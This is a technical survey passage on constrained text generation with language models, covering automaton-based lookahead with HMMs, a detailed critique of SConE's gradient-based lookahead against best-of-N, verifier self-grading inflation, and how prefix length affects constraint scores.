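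A nondeterministic automaton, or NFA, may have several possible next states for the same token, and it accepts a text if any path ends in an accepting state. It can follow a separate path for each name that could begin the pair, so 42 states are enough. But a text with two such pairs has two accepting paths. Dang and colleagues prove that multiplying an HMM by an NFA weights each text by its number of accepting paths, so this text would count double. With a DFA, every accepted text has exactly one path, so the product is the HMM's true conditional distribution.

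Counting each text only once is hard in general. Even computing how many texts of a given length an NFA accepts is #P-hard, as is exact lookahead in a language model. Sun and Meel (2026) therefore use an estimate in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*. Their program works backwards through the automaton and stores random samples of valid continuations for each state. When several states could produce the same continuation, the program assigns it to the first of those states in a fixed order, so that it is counted only once.

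Under mild assumptions, the estimate is within a chosen percentage of the HMM's true satisfaction probability, with a chosen level of confidence. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the NFA, the length of the text and the precision. The guarantee covers the error relative to exact lookahead with the HMM, but not the difference between the HMM and the base model, which may well be larger.

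#### Nested structures

Neither kind of finite automaton can check nesting of unlimited depth, because matching the brackets requires remembering all the ones still open. Prompting isn't a reliable substitute. In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) asked four open models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a short, correctly nested sequence of square and angle brackets. All four failed consistently, though they did better with the more familiar pair of round and square brackets.

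A pushdown automaton handles nesting with a stack, a list from which it can remove only the latest entry. Deterministic pushdown automata can handle the grammars of many data formats and programming languages. For a text of limited length, a developer could turn the automaton into a DFA with one state for every possible stack, but two kinds of brackets nested 40 deep give about a trillion stacks.

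Scribner and colleagues treat the stack entries one at a time, which avoids listing the stacks. To empty a stack, the automaton must first remove the top entry, which takes some number of tokens $u$, and then clear the rest in the tokens that remain. For each value of $u$, the program multiplies the probabilities of these two steps, then adds the products to get the probability of finishing on time. The two steps are linked by the HMM's hidden state when the top entry is removed, so the program sums over that state as well. It needs a table only for single entries, and can combine the table's values for a stack of any height.

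If the output length is fixed in advance, this gives the exact probability under the HMM that the constraint will be satisfied, in polynomial time, and every output follows the grammar. As with DFAs, the accuracy of the weighting among valid tokens is limited by how well the HMM approximates the base model.

#### Rules about syntax and meaning

Some outputs must satisfy rules at more than one level. For example, a household robot's plan has to be in the right format, and each action has to be possible when its turn comes. The robot can't put a plate into a closed dishwasher. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Meta-Ctrl* that a single DFA over tokens would need 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Their method uses one automaton for the format, which reads tokens, and another for the plan, which reads whole actions. Together the two have 57,000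 states and need 1.6 gigabytes.

The separation is exact if each sequence of actions can be written in tokens in only one way, which the format rule can enforce. If a task provably has no valid plan, the program uses the format rule alone, and the guarantee about actions no longer holds.

In a test of the method on 100 household tasks, an unconstrained eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved none, and only 1% of its plans could be carried out. Enforcing the format changed neither figure. When the program also enforced the rules about actions, every plan could be carried out from start to finish, but only 47% achieved the task's goal according to the benchmark's own evaluator. The guarantee covers the rules the developers wrote down, and in about half the tasks those rules didn't capture everything the evaluator required.

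## Gradient-based lookahead tested against best-of-N

Methods that use a hidden Markov model in place of the base model can compute lookahead exactly, and TRACE also replaces the verifier with a product of word weights. SConE keeps the neural verifier. It drafts a rough ending for each candidate token, scores the draft with the verifier, and uses the verifier's gradient to estimate the scores of similar endings. Ahmed and colleagues published SConE in May 2025 and tested it against best-of-N on toxicity, sentiment and topic, using the same verifier for both methods.

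### Drafting an ending for each candidate

At each step, SConE considers the ten most probable next tokens under the base model and drafts a plausible continuation for each. Ordinary rollouts would run the base model once for every token of every draft. SConE instead does most of the drafting with ModernBERT, a masked language model, which predicts a missing token from the text on both sides of it.

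The drafting procedure is a fast approximation to Gibbs sampling. The program starts with a crude continuation, hides the token at one position, and draws a replacement from the masked model's prediction, given all the other tokens. Repeating this at many positions makes the continuation more coherent. With exact conditional probabilities and enough repetitions, this would produce a draw from the base model's distribution. But computing one exact conditional probability would take a run of the base model for every token in the vocabulary, so the program uses ModernBERT's prediction instead and stops after a few rounds.

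To save more time, several workers revise different positions at once without waiting for each other, an approach known as Hogwild. One worker may choose a word to fit a neighbouring word that another has just replaced, which makes the drafts less accurate. Ahmed and colleagues accept this because they only need a rough idea of how the text will continue.

In the experiments, the program ran two of these sampling chains for 20 iterations per prefix and kept every fifth state, which would give eight drafts. Each chain started from 25 tokens sampled from the base model, so the method still requires some ordinary generation. The lookahead is also limited to those 25 tokens. That covers the whole output in the toxicity tests, where texts had at most 25 tokens, but in the topic tests, where texts had up to 60, it covers less than half of a 60-token text when generation begins.

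### Extrapolating from a draft with the gradient

Eight drafts are a small sample, and the earlier section on rollouts showed how noisy such estimates can be. SConE therefore tries to learn more from each draft. Write $s$ for a complete draft, including the prefix and the candidate token, and $s_{-i}$ for the same draft with token $i$ hidden. The program defines a distribution over texts similar to the draft:

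$$\tilde p_s(y) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid s_{-i})$$

Each position has its own list of plausible words, given the rest of the draft, and the program treats the positions as independent. A text gets a high probability if each of its words would fit into the draft.

The first layer of the verifier turns each token $v$ into an embedding, a list of numbers $e(v)$. Let $\bar e(y)$ be the average embedding of the tokens in a text. Because the positions are independent, the expected value of this average is easy to compute:

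$$\mu_s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p(v \mid s_{-i})\,e(v)$$

The prefix tokens are already fixed, so they contribute their own embeddings. Ahmed and colleagues describe the calculation using probabilistic circuits, a general family of computation graphs that can handle more complicated distributions. When positions are independent, the calculation reduces to the double sum above, which goes through the vocabulary once per position yet accounts for every possible combination of words.

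The verifier's score $\phi$ is not a simple function of the average embedding, so the program approximates it with a straight line through the draft's own score:

$$E[\phi(y)] \approx \phi(s) + \nabla\phi(s)\cdot\big(\mu_s - \bar e(s)\big)$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. The first term is the verifier's actual score for the draft. The gradient $\nabla\phi(s)$ measures how fast the score changes as the embedding moves in each direction, and the bracketed term is the distance from the draft to the average similar text. As with rollouts, the program multiplies the base probability of each of the ten candidates by its estimate and samples one token.

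#### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with "fairly" at 0, "really" at 0.2, "good" at 0.4 and "great" at 0.6. Let the verifier's score for positive sentiment be $\phi = 1/(1+e^{-2m})$, where $m$ is the average embedding of a text. The slope of this score with respect to $m$ is $2\phi(1-\phi)$.

The draft is "fairly good", so $m = 0.2$, the score is 0.599 and the slope is 0.481. The masked model finds "fairly" and "really" equally likely as the first word, and "good" and "great" equally likely as the second. The expected embeddings are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. The estimate is

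$$0.599 + 0.481 \times (0.3 - 0.2) = 0.647$$

The true average score of the four possible texts is 0.645. Suppose the base model gives this candidate token a probability of 0.4, and the only alternative has a probability of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.30. Multiplying each token's probability by its estimate gives 0.259 for the candidate and 0.18 for the alternative. After normalizing, the candidate's probability rises from 40% to 59%.

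The gradient makes the estimate depend less on which draft the program produces. The four drafts have scores between 0.60 and 0.69, and a single rollout would return one of these scores. With the gradient correction, each draft gives an estimate of 0.646 or 0.647, assuming the masked model's word probabilities stay the same.

### Where linear extrapolation fails

The correction works in this example because the scores lie in a range where the verifier's curve is almost straight. Suppose instead that the draft is "simply dreadful", with "simply" at 0 and "dreadful" at −4, and that the masked model assigns equal probability to "dreadful" and "delightful", which is at +4, as the second word. Half of the similar texts have $m = -2$ and a score of 0.018, and half have $m = 2$ and a score of 0.982, so the true average is 0.5.

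At the draft, the slope is only 0.035. Moving from −2 to the expected value of 0 adds 0.071, for an estimate of 0.089. If the program had drafted "simply delightful" instead, the same calculation would give 0.911. The correction barely reduces the difference between the two estimates, so the program has to average over many drafts.

The curve is typically almost flat for drafts that clearly fail. With this verifier, the slope is 0.5 when the draft scores 0.5 but only 0.002 when it scores 0.001. The gradient is therefore least informative for constraints that almost every draft fails, where guidance would help most.

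The straight-line estimate can also fall outside the range of possible scores. For a draft with $m = 0$, a score of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5, the estimate is 1.25 if similar texts have an average $m$ of 1.5, and −0.25 if their average is −1.5. A negative number can't serve as a weight, so a program has to cut such values off.

Using the average embedding causes a different error, because the average doesn't record which words occur together. A distribution split evenly between "not bad" and "very good" has the same expected embedding as one split evenly between "not good" and "very bad", since both contain the same four words in equal amounts. The formula therefore gives both the same estimate, although only the first is favourable. Word order affects the result only through the score and gradient of the draft.

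Earlier methods had more serious trouble with gradients of this kind. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) introduced *MuCoLa*, which changes a whole text at once by moving its embeddings along the gradient, adding noise, and replacing each result with the nearest real word. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) point out that a function's gradients at the embeddings of real words don't determine how it scores other words.

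For instance, suppose two words are at 0 and 1. One verifier returns 0 everywhere, and another returns $3x^2 - 2x^3$, which is 0 at the first word and 1 at the second. Both functions have zero slope at both words, so linear extrapolation from the first word predicts a score of 0 for the second under either verifier. This is correct for the constant verifier, but the cubic one gives the second word a score of 1.

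In a toy model with a two-word vocabulary, Du and colleagues found that MuCoLa came close to the intended distribution for some step sizes but never matched it. An approximation can therefore be useful even when it is wrong in principle. SConE also makes new drafts at every token and scores them with the real verifier, a safeguard that a single extrapolation lacks. The published comparisons don't include a version that averages the drafts' scores without using the gradient, so they don't show how much the gradient contributes.

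### The experiments

For toxicity, Ahmed and colleagues used the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with 400 prompts, half of them toxic, from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. The verifier was a toxicity classifier built on RoBERTa. They steered the model away from toxic text in one test and towards it in another, which shows how each method performs when the base model rarely satisfies the constraint.

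For the sentiment task, they used GPT-2 tuned on IMDB film reviews. The prompts were the first two to eight words of 600 real reviews, half of them positive, and the constraint was to finish the review positively. For the topic task, they returned to Llama with 300 prompts of eight to twelve words on six topics, including politics, history and food.

Best-of-N chose each output from N = 10 samples. In the toxicity and sentiment tests, every method produced ten outputs per prompt, so best-of-N generated 100 complete texts for each prompt. All the tests used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to measure perplexity.

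| Test | Measure | Unsteered | Best-of-10 | SConE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from toxicity | Toxic probability (lower is better) | 37.25 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| | Perplexity | 12.18 | 15.46 | 14.88 |
| Towards toxicity | Toxic probability (higher is better) | 37.25 | 62.50 | 93.75 |
| | Perplexity | 12.18 | 13.97 | 23.87 |
| Positive sentiment | Average score | 57.10 | 60.66 | 93.06 |
| | Perplexity | 21.18 | 10.84 | 20.96 |
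| Topic | Average score | 91.87 | 97.52 | 99.07 |
| | Perplexity | 6.16 | 8.42 | 7.39 |

SConE satisfies the constraint better than best-of-N in every test. Its perplexity is slightly lower in two tests and much higher in the other two (see the section on perplexity).

#### Steering away from toxicity

The toxic probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the ten outputs was toxic. SConE's 0.25% is one prompt out of 400, and best-of-N's 2.75% is eleven. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. SConE's advantage is probably real, but the difference is only ten prompts.

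It's possible to work out what kind of prompts they were. Best-of-10 returns a toxic text only when all ten candidates are toxic. If the base model writes toxic text with probability $q$, at least one of ten best-of-10 outputs is toxic with probability

$$1-\left(1-q^{10}\right)^{10}$$

This is only 1% when $q$ is 0.5 but reaches 50% when $q$ is about 0.76. So best-of-N's failures probably come from a handful of prompts that the base model nearly always continues with something toxic. Nine of the eleven were in the toxic half of the set. Ten samples were enough for the great majority of prompts.

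#### Steering towards toxicity

In the opposite direction, the same measure becomes generous, because a single toxic output out of ten counts as success. Best-of-N succeeds on a prompt if any of its 100 candidates is toxic. By that standard, the results for the two halves of the prompt set are:

| Prompts | Unsteered | Best-of-10 | SConE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 10.0% | 37.0% | 88.0% |
| Toxic | 64.5% | 88.0% | 99.5% |

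The largest gap is on the non-toxic prompts, where the base model seldom writes anything toxic. Ahmed and colleagues explain that best-of-N may then have no toxic candidate to choose, as its success formula implies. If one text in 200 is toxic, for example, 100 candidates include no toxic text 61% of the time. SConE can raise the probability of toxic text at every token.

This is the paper's best evidence for lookahead, but it doesn't show that SConE reliably produces toxic text when asked. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally hard, SConE would reach 88% with only 19% of its individual outputs toxic, and best-of-N would reach 37% with 4.5%. The prompts surely differ, so the true shares are probably higher. The paper's other measure, the highest toxicity score among the ten outputs, has the same limitation. It is the worst case when the aim is to avoid toxicity, but the best case when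 the aim is to produce it.

#### Keeping to a topic

The topic test leaves little room for improvement, since unsteered text already averages 91.87. Ahmed and colleagues think the longer prompts may be the reason, a possibility the next section discusses. They also report average topic probabilities of 86.2% for unsteered sampling, 95.4% for best-of-N and 98.4% for SConE.

According to the caption, this is the share of prompts for which at least 90% of the outputs score above 0.8. With 50 prompts per topic, each topic's share would have to be a multiple of 2%, but the values include 97.2% and 99.6%, and all are multiples of 0.4%, or one in 250. The figures therefore seem to be shares of individual outputs, with five outputs per prompt. If so, 207 of 1,500 unsteered outputs missed the threshold, compared with 69 from best-of-N and 24 from SConE. Food was the hardest topic for both steering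 methods, with 10.4% of best-of-N's outputs and 6.4% of SConE's missing the threshold.

### The sentiment figures don't fit together

On average sentiment, SConE leads best-of-N by 32 points, the largest difference in the results table. It is also the least reliable. Ahmed and colleagues report different best-of-N results in the table and in their discussion of it, and they add that SConE does about 14 points better on both measures:

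| Method | Measure | Results table | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | Sentiment probability | 95.83 | 70.83 |
| | Average of the lowest score in ten outputs | 15.24 | 70.79 |
| SConE | Sentiment probability | 100.00 | about 85 |
| | Average of the lowest score in ten outputs | 84.50 | about 85 |

Part of the confusion comes from inconsistent definitions of sentiment probability. The general description of the metrics counts a prompt as a success if at least one output scores 0.8 or more, but the caption requires nine out of ten, and the discussion also refers to positive reviews "at least 90% of the time".

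The table's figures must count prompts with at least one good output. Unsteered sampling has a sentiment probability of 95.5%. Under the stricter definition, nine out of ten outputs would have scored above 0.8 on that many prompts, so the average score would have been at least $0.955 \times 0.9 \times 0.8$, or 69 out of 100, but it was only 57.10. The figures in the discussion probably use the stricter definition.

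The lowest scores still differ, although their definition isn't in dispute. Best-of-N has 15.24 in one place and 70.79 in the other. The higher figure is much more plausible. In ten attempts per prompt, unsteered sampling produced at least one text with a score of 0.8 or more for 95.5% of prompts. Best-of-10 also has ten attempts for each output, so it should return such a text about as often. Its average score should then be at least $0.955 \times 0.8 = 0.764$, or about 76 on a 100-point scale, rather than 60.66.

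Best-of-N used different sampling settings, but these would explain the result only if they made positive reviews far rarer. The table's best-of-N row looks more like ordinary sampling than selection. Its average is 60.66, compared with 57.10 for unsteered text, and its lowest scores average 15.24, compared with 12.83. The row may describe candidates before the verifier chose among them.

An earlier experiment also suggests that best-of-N should do well on this task. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) used the same film-review model, the same sentiment classifier and prompts of similar length. It compared best-of-N with several ways of fine-tuning the model to write positive reviews, including reinforcement learning. Best-of-N achieved the best combination of high scores and closeness to the original model. By the earlier ranking argument, the best of ten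 samples should score higher than an ordinary sample 91% of the time. Ordinary samples on this task range from very negative to very positive, so it would be strange for best-of-N to win that often but raise the average score by less than four points.

If the figures in the discussion are right, SConE's advantage is much smaller than it appears in the table. An average can't be below the average of the lowest scores, so best-of-N would have averaged at least 70.79, and SConE's lead would be at most 22 points. The lead would probably be well below that, because best-of-N's typical output would score higher than its worst. The perplexity of 10.84 may come from the same doubtful set of outputs, in which case comparing it with SConE's 20.96 isn't fair either.

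The paper also gives SConE's average topic score as 98.89 in the text but 99.07 in the table. The six topic scores average 99.07, so the table is right, and the difference is too small to matter.

The claim in the May 2025 version's abstract that outputs satisfy the constraint with a probability above 95% is too strong. SConE reached 93.75% when steering towards toxicity, even by the generous measure, and about 85% on sentiment by the strict one. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2025, and the abstract in the conference listing uses only the phrase "with high probability". The listing has no corrected tables, and by December 2026 nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a newer direct test of SConE against best-of-N.

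### The settings for best-of-N

Ahmed and colleagues tested best-of-N only with N = 10. Its success rate on a given prompt depends entirely on N and the base rate, so testing one value of N can't show how well the method can do. The share of non-toxic prompts that produced a toxic text rose from 10% with ten unsteered samples to 37% with ten best-of-N outputs, which were chosen from 100 candidates. A larger N would probably have raised the share further, but two figures aren't enough to predict by how much, especially since the sampling settings changed between them.

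The comparison also didn't give both methods the same amount of computation. Best-of-N generates 100 texts per prompt to return ten. SConE returns ten without discarding any, but it drafts and scores continuations of ten candidates for every token. How this affects a comparison at equal budget is covered in the section on cost.

The sampling settings may have put best-of-N at a disadvantage on rare constraints. Its candidates came from truncated sampling with top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, and min-p removes every token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one. Ahmed and colleagues chose these settings for fairness, because SConE uses them for the first 25 tokens of each draft.

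But SConE chooses its actual output from the ten most probable tokens. Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of 0.40 and an insult is sixth on the list with 0.03. Min-p removes everything below 0.04, so the insult can never appear at that point in a best-of-N candidate, however large N is, but SConE can still choose it. When the base model is less certain, SConE may be the more restricted method, since more than ten words may survive min-p and SConE can use only ten. Toxic continuations of harmless prompts probably depend on improbable words more than harmless continuations do, so some of the 51-point gap on non-toxic prompts may come from these settings.

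Unsteered sampling used neither top-p nor min-p and ran with the software's default settings, so the difference between the unsteered and best-of-N columns reflects both selection and truncation. A row for ordinary samples with top-p and min-p would have separated the two effects and shown whether truncation could explain the low sentiment scores.

The only other method in the tests was beam search, which doesn't take the constraint into account. It reduced the toxic probability to 17.25%, but Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to repetitive text. They didn't test FUDGE, sequential Monte Carlo or any method based on a hidden Markov model. The results are evidence that looking ahead can beat selecting from ten finished texts, but they don't show whether gradients are the best way to look ahead.

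### Grading with the verifier that did the steering

The verifier that guided generation also produced all the satisfaction scores. Ahmed and colleagues argue that its score can count as the true measure of the attribute because it steers generation. This makes sense as a test of the algorithm, because if SConE's drafts and linear estimates were useless, its outputs wouldn't have scored well with any verifier, including the one that steered them. But a high score is weaker evidence of how a human reader would judge the text.

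SConE is meant to approximate the base model's distribution weighted by the verifier's score, so a higher score isn't always better, even as a test of the algorithm. If a prompt leads to texts scoring 0.9 and 0.1 equally often, exact sampling from that weighted distribution would average 0.82, while best-of-10 would average 0.899 because it picks the high-scoring text more often than the target distribution does. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how close either method comes to the target distribution.

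#### How large the inflation can be

Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, measured the effect of changing the grader. Their method repeatedly proposes a new word for one position and accepts or rejects it according to a combination of fluency and a classifier's score. They used it to write positive or negative text from short prompts and compared it with PPLM, an older method that steers GPT-2 with gradients from a different classifier. They then graded both sets of texts twice, with the classifier that had steered Mix and Match and with an external one. The figures are the percentages of texts that each classifier judged to have the intended sentiment:

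| Length in tokens | Steering classifier: Mix and Match | Steering classifier: PPLM | External classifier: Mix and Match | External classifier: PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.3 | 71.7 | 65.1 | 58.0 |
| 20 | 96.3 | 74.5 | 65.9 | 57.6 |
| 50 | 93.8 | 73.6 | 68.6 | 60.7 |

Mix and Match stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 20–23 points to 7–8. Guessing between the two possible sentiments would score 50%, so the results that looked nearly perfect are modest.

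Steering accounts for only part of the drop. Mix and Match loses 25 to 30 points, but PPLM also loses 13 to 17, although neither classifier had steered it, which suggests that the external classifier was stricter. The difference, about 12 to 16 points, is a rough estimate of how much a method gains from being graded by the classifier that steered it. The external classifier makes mistakes too. Both classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews, and many of the prompts, such as "the lake", have little to do with reviews.

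In another of their experiments, the choice of measure reversed the ranking. The task was to rewrite sentences so that a character seemed more or less active, for example by replacing "needed new shoes" with "got new shoes". A version steered by a classifier satisfied that classifier 96.5% of the time but scored only 69.0% on a list of active and passive verbs. A version steered by the verb list scored 86.0% on the list but satisfied the classifier only 23.1% of the time. A developer could not tell from either measure alone which version wrote better sentences.

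*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) provides a more extreme case, using a different kind of control. It studied models that write restaurant reviews from a short numerical code. During training, a network turns real reviews into codes, and small classifiers predict attributes such as sentiment, cuisine and tense from the codes. After training, a program can adjust a code until the classifiers predict the requested attributes.

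The adjustment succeeded according to the classifiers, but an external evaluator measured accuracy of only 41% to 47% on the generated reviews across four models, compared with about 42.5% for random guessing. Many of the texts were repetitive or unrelated to restaurants. The adjusted codes were three to seven times as far from the training data as codes that worked, in a region where the classifiers' predictions were mostly uninformative. Adding a penalty for moving away from the training data raised accuracy to 57.4% on GPT-2 and 52.8% on a Llama model.

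SConE's search is more restricted. It chooses real words from the ten the base model rates most probable and weights every choice by the base probability, which should keep the output close to ordinary text. A collapse like the one Bing and Shao describe is therefore unlikely, and the perplexity figures show no sign of one. Their experiment is still relevant because it shows that a steering classifier can completely fail to detect wrong output.

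#### Why SConE may benefit more

Best-of-N also uses the verifier to select its outputs, so both methods have inflated scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. Best-of-10 can make a text at most ten times as likely, so if the verifier wrongly gives a high score to an odd phrase that occurs once in 10,000 samples, best-of-10 returns it at most once in 1,000.

SConE has no such limit, because it adjusts the probabilities again at every token. Ten steps that each double the probability of the right token make a text about 1,000 times as likely. This lets SConE produce toxic text from harmless prompts, but it can also lead SConE to text that the verifier misjudges. So some of SConE's lead probably reflects its greater ability to satisfy this particular classifier. The effect is likely to be smallest in the detoxification test, where most ordinary outputs are acceptable, so neither method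 has to move far from the base model. It could be substantial when steering towards toxicity, where SConE's perplexity is also much higher.

#### Using a separate grader

Other researchers have avoided the problem by using different models for steering and grading. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* graded the sentiment of outputs using three external classifiers with different training data. For texts of 12 and 20 tokens, a version of MuCoLa steered by two classifiers was more accurate than all the methods it was compared with. Having to satisfy both classifiers leaves less room for exploiting the mistakes of either.

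Amini and colleagues did something similar in a second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model to select the best of 100 summaries and a separate 6.9-billion-parameter one to grade the results. Best-of-N still came first, so its advantage there didn't depend on using the same model to select and grade. But the two reward models were closely related and may have made some of the same mistakes.

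*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested best-of-N on GSM8K, with 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 math problems. The score used to select answers didn't show which N gave the highest accuracy. The paper's method, BoN-DR, therefore selects outputs with one score and evaluates them with a separate estimate of their quality. With enough data, its conclusions remain statistically valid even if the quality estimate is imperfect.

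Even an ordinary second classifier would help a great deal in evaluating SConE. Anyone with the generated texts could rescore them with other toxicity, sentiment and topic classifiers, without rerunning SConE or best-of-N. If SConE kept its lead when steering towards toxicity, that would be strong evidence that lookahead reaches texts that selection from ten samples misses. A fall as large as the one in *Mix and Match* would leave SConE ahead on toxicity, but it could erase the lead on sentiment, which may be only about 14 points.

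## How the length of the prefix affects constraint scores

In the SConE experiments, unsteered text averaged about 92 out of 100 for staying on topic but about 57 for positive film reviews. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the longer topic prompts may explain the high scores. A longer prompt could change the chance that the finished text will meet the constraint. It could also change how accurately a verifier can estimate that chance from unfinished text. Both effects make scores vary with length, so they are easy to confuse.

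### The average doesn't depend on length

By the Bellman identity, the future satisfaction probability $V$ of a prefix is the weighted average of its values one token later. Applying this at every step shows that the average of $V$ over all the texts the base model might write from a prompt equals the base rate, however many tokens have been generated.

In the two-token example, the average after one token equals the base rate:

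$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059$$

After the second token, $V$ is 1 for 5.9% of texts and 0 for the rest, which again averages 0.059.

Mudgal and colleagues derive the property from the law of total probability. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-token average for any numerical score and calls the expected final score of a prefix its oracle potential.

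The average stays constant, but the individual values spread out towards 0 and 1. If the verifier only passes or fails a text, each value must end at 0 or 1. $V(1-V)$ measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is 0.25 when $V$ is 0.5, and zero when $V$ is 0 or 1. The outcome for a single text can become less predictable for a while, as when *b* raises $V$ from 0.059 to 0.5, but the average of $V(1-V)$ never rises as the base model adds tokens.

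### What a longer prompt leaves to change

The same product, $V(1-V)$, is the gain from a second sample in best-of-N, because two samples contain a success with probability $1-(1-V)^2$. This gain is a concave function of $V$, so when the base model has written the prompt's extra words, a longer prompt can reduce the average gain but not increase it. The same is true of any larger N, because the gain over a single sample, $1-(1-V)^N-V$, is also concave in $V$.

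The table shows the two-token example when a method takes over after the base model has already written zero, one or two tokens:

| Tokens already fixed | Average $V$ | Average $V(1-V)$ | Best-of-10 success | Exact lookahead success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 46% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 19% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% |

With one token fixed, best-of-10 succeeds nearly always after *b* but less than 10% of the time after *a*, and most texts start with *a*. Exact lookahead can still succeed from any prompt with $V$ above zero, so its advantage over best-of-N can grow with the length of the prompt. Practical lookahead methods will lose some of that advantage because they use noisy estimates to find rare continuations.

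When the verifier reads the prompt as part of the text, the prompt alone can determine the result, and then no method can change it. *PREADD* (2023), a paper on another steering method, measured toxicity this way. After toxic prompts, the unsteered model's texts scored 0.757, and texts from four methods of reducing toxicity scored between 0.742 and 0.774. The prompts were already so toxic that they hid most of the difference between methods.

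Whether the average stays constant also depends on where the prompts come from. Suppose we cut prompts only from texts that end in "good". Of these texts, 85% start with *b*, so the average of $V$ rises from 0.059 to 0.425 after one token and to 1 after two. For prompts cut from failing texts, the average falls from 0.059 to 0.036 and then to 0. A longer prompt therefore raises or lowers the score depending on whether its content makes the constraint more or less likely to be met.

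### SConE's prompts

The film-review prompts had two to eight words, and the topic prompts had eight to twelve. Ahmed and colleagues' two tests also differed in task, base model, verifier and output length, so the 35-point difference in unsteered scores doesn't show how much prompt length matters.

A more specific problem is that the topic prompts came from documents already labelled with the topic in question, much like the prompts cut from successful texts in the example above. The first ten words of an article on politics usually reveal its subject, and a language model tends to stay on it. The film prompts, by contrast, came from equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Longer topic prompts may have raised the scores, as Ahmed and colleagues claim, but only because those prompts were on topic.

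The topic verifier may also have scored the prompt, since the paper's formulas score the prompt and continuation together. If so, the prompt would have raised the topic scores directly. The toxicity verifier probably scored only the continuation. After toxic prompts, the highest toxicity score among SConE's ten outputs averaged 2.4 out of 100, which would be hard to achieve if the prompt counted.

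Changing the base model matters because the same prompt can have a different base rate in each model. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts. Of these, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model, and 18 from all seven. Each model answered each prompt once, so some of this variation is due to chance.

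The toxicity prompts isolate the effect of content better, because the model, verifier and output limit were the same for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Without steering, at least one of ten outputs was toxic for 64.5% of the toxic prompts and 10% of the non-toxic ones. If all prompts within a group were equally likely to produce toxic output, about 10% of individual outputs would be toxic in the first group and 1% in the second. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that prompts in the collection average 11.7 tokens, roughly the length of the topic prompts. So prompts of similar length can have a high or a low base rate, depending on their content.

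The small Llama model was much more likely to produce toxic text after a toxic opening, but the link between prompt and continuation is much weaker in the human-written sentences from which the prompts came. *RealToxicityPrompts* split each sentence in half and found a correlation of −0.08 between the toxicity of the two halves. This may be partly because the sample contained equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of toxicity. If a toxic sentence has a harmless first half, the toxicity must be in the second half.

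On film reviews, the content of the opening made less difference. Unsteered text averaged 61.04 after openings of positive reviews and 53.16 after openings of negative ones. A reviewer's verdict is rarely clear from the first two to eight words, so longer openings would probably move the two averages further apart while leaving the overall average about the same.

### Scoring unfinished text

Best-of-N gives the verifier only finished texts, and SConE drafts an ending before scoring. Many other lookahead methods score the prefix itself, using either an ordinary verifier or a trained prefix scorer.

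A verifier trained only on finished texts may score fragments badly. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained on preferences between complete responses may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones. The training objective requires only that the preferred complete response score higher than the rejected one, so it doesn't directly constrain the scores of fragments. Real reward models may still score fragments better than arbitrarily, because neural networks often generalize to some extent to new kinds of input.

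Even a correct judgement of a prefix can poorly predict the finished text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that first says poaching is illegal and then, after "However", provides a step-by-step guide. A classifier that saw only the opening would be right to call it harmless, even though the full response is harmful.

Training on prefixes can help, though the labels are noisy. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out that datasets usually contain only one or a few complete texts for each prefix, so a good prefix can get a bad label because of one poor ending.

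No scorer can predict with certainty an outcome that the text hasn't yet determined. In the two-token example, the exact values after one token have a correlation of only 0.62 with the final result. A weak early correlation therefore doesn't prove that a scorer is bad.

#### Accuracy by position

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut pairs of chatbot responses to the same length and checked whether reward models still gave the higher score to the one people had preferred when comparing the full responses. The models did this for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. Mudgal and colleagues' reward model reached 71% on complete responses from the same dataset, HH-RLHF. The two experiments used different models, but they suggest that reward models improve on guessing only about half as much with 50 tokens as with complete responses.

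The openings contained little information about which full response would be preferred. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the fragments in place of human judges. These judgements agreed with the preference for the full response less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. The reward models' low accuracy at 5 tokens is therefore probably not due only to a failure to handle unfinished text.

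*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports much stronger agreement between a reward model's partial and final scores. On 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, their correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. But if three blocks make up most of a response, both scores cover nearly the same text. A correlation across prompts can also be high just because some prompts lead to better responses than others.

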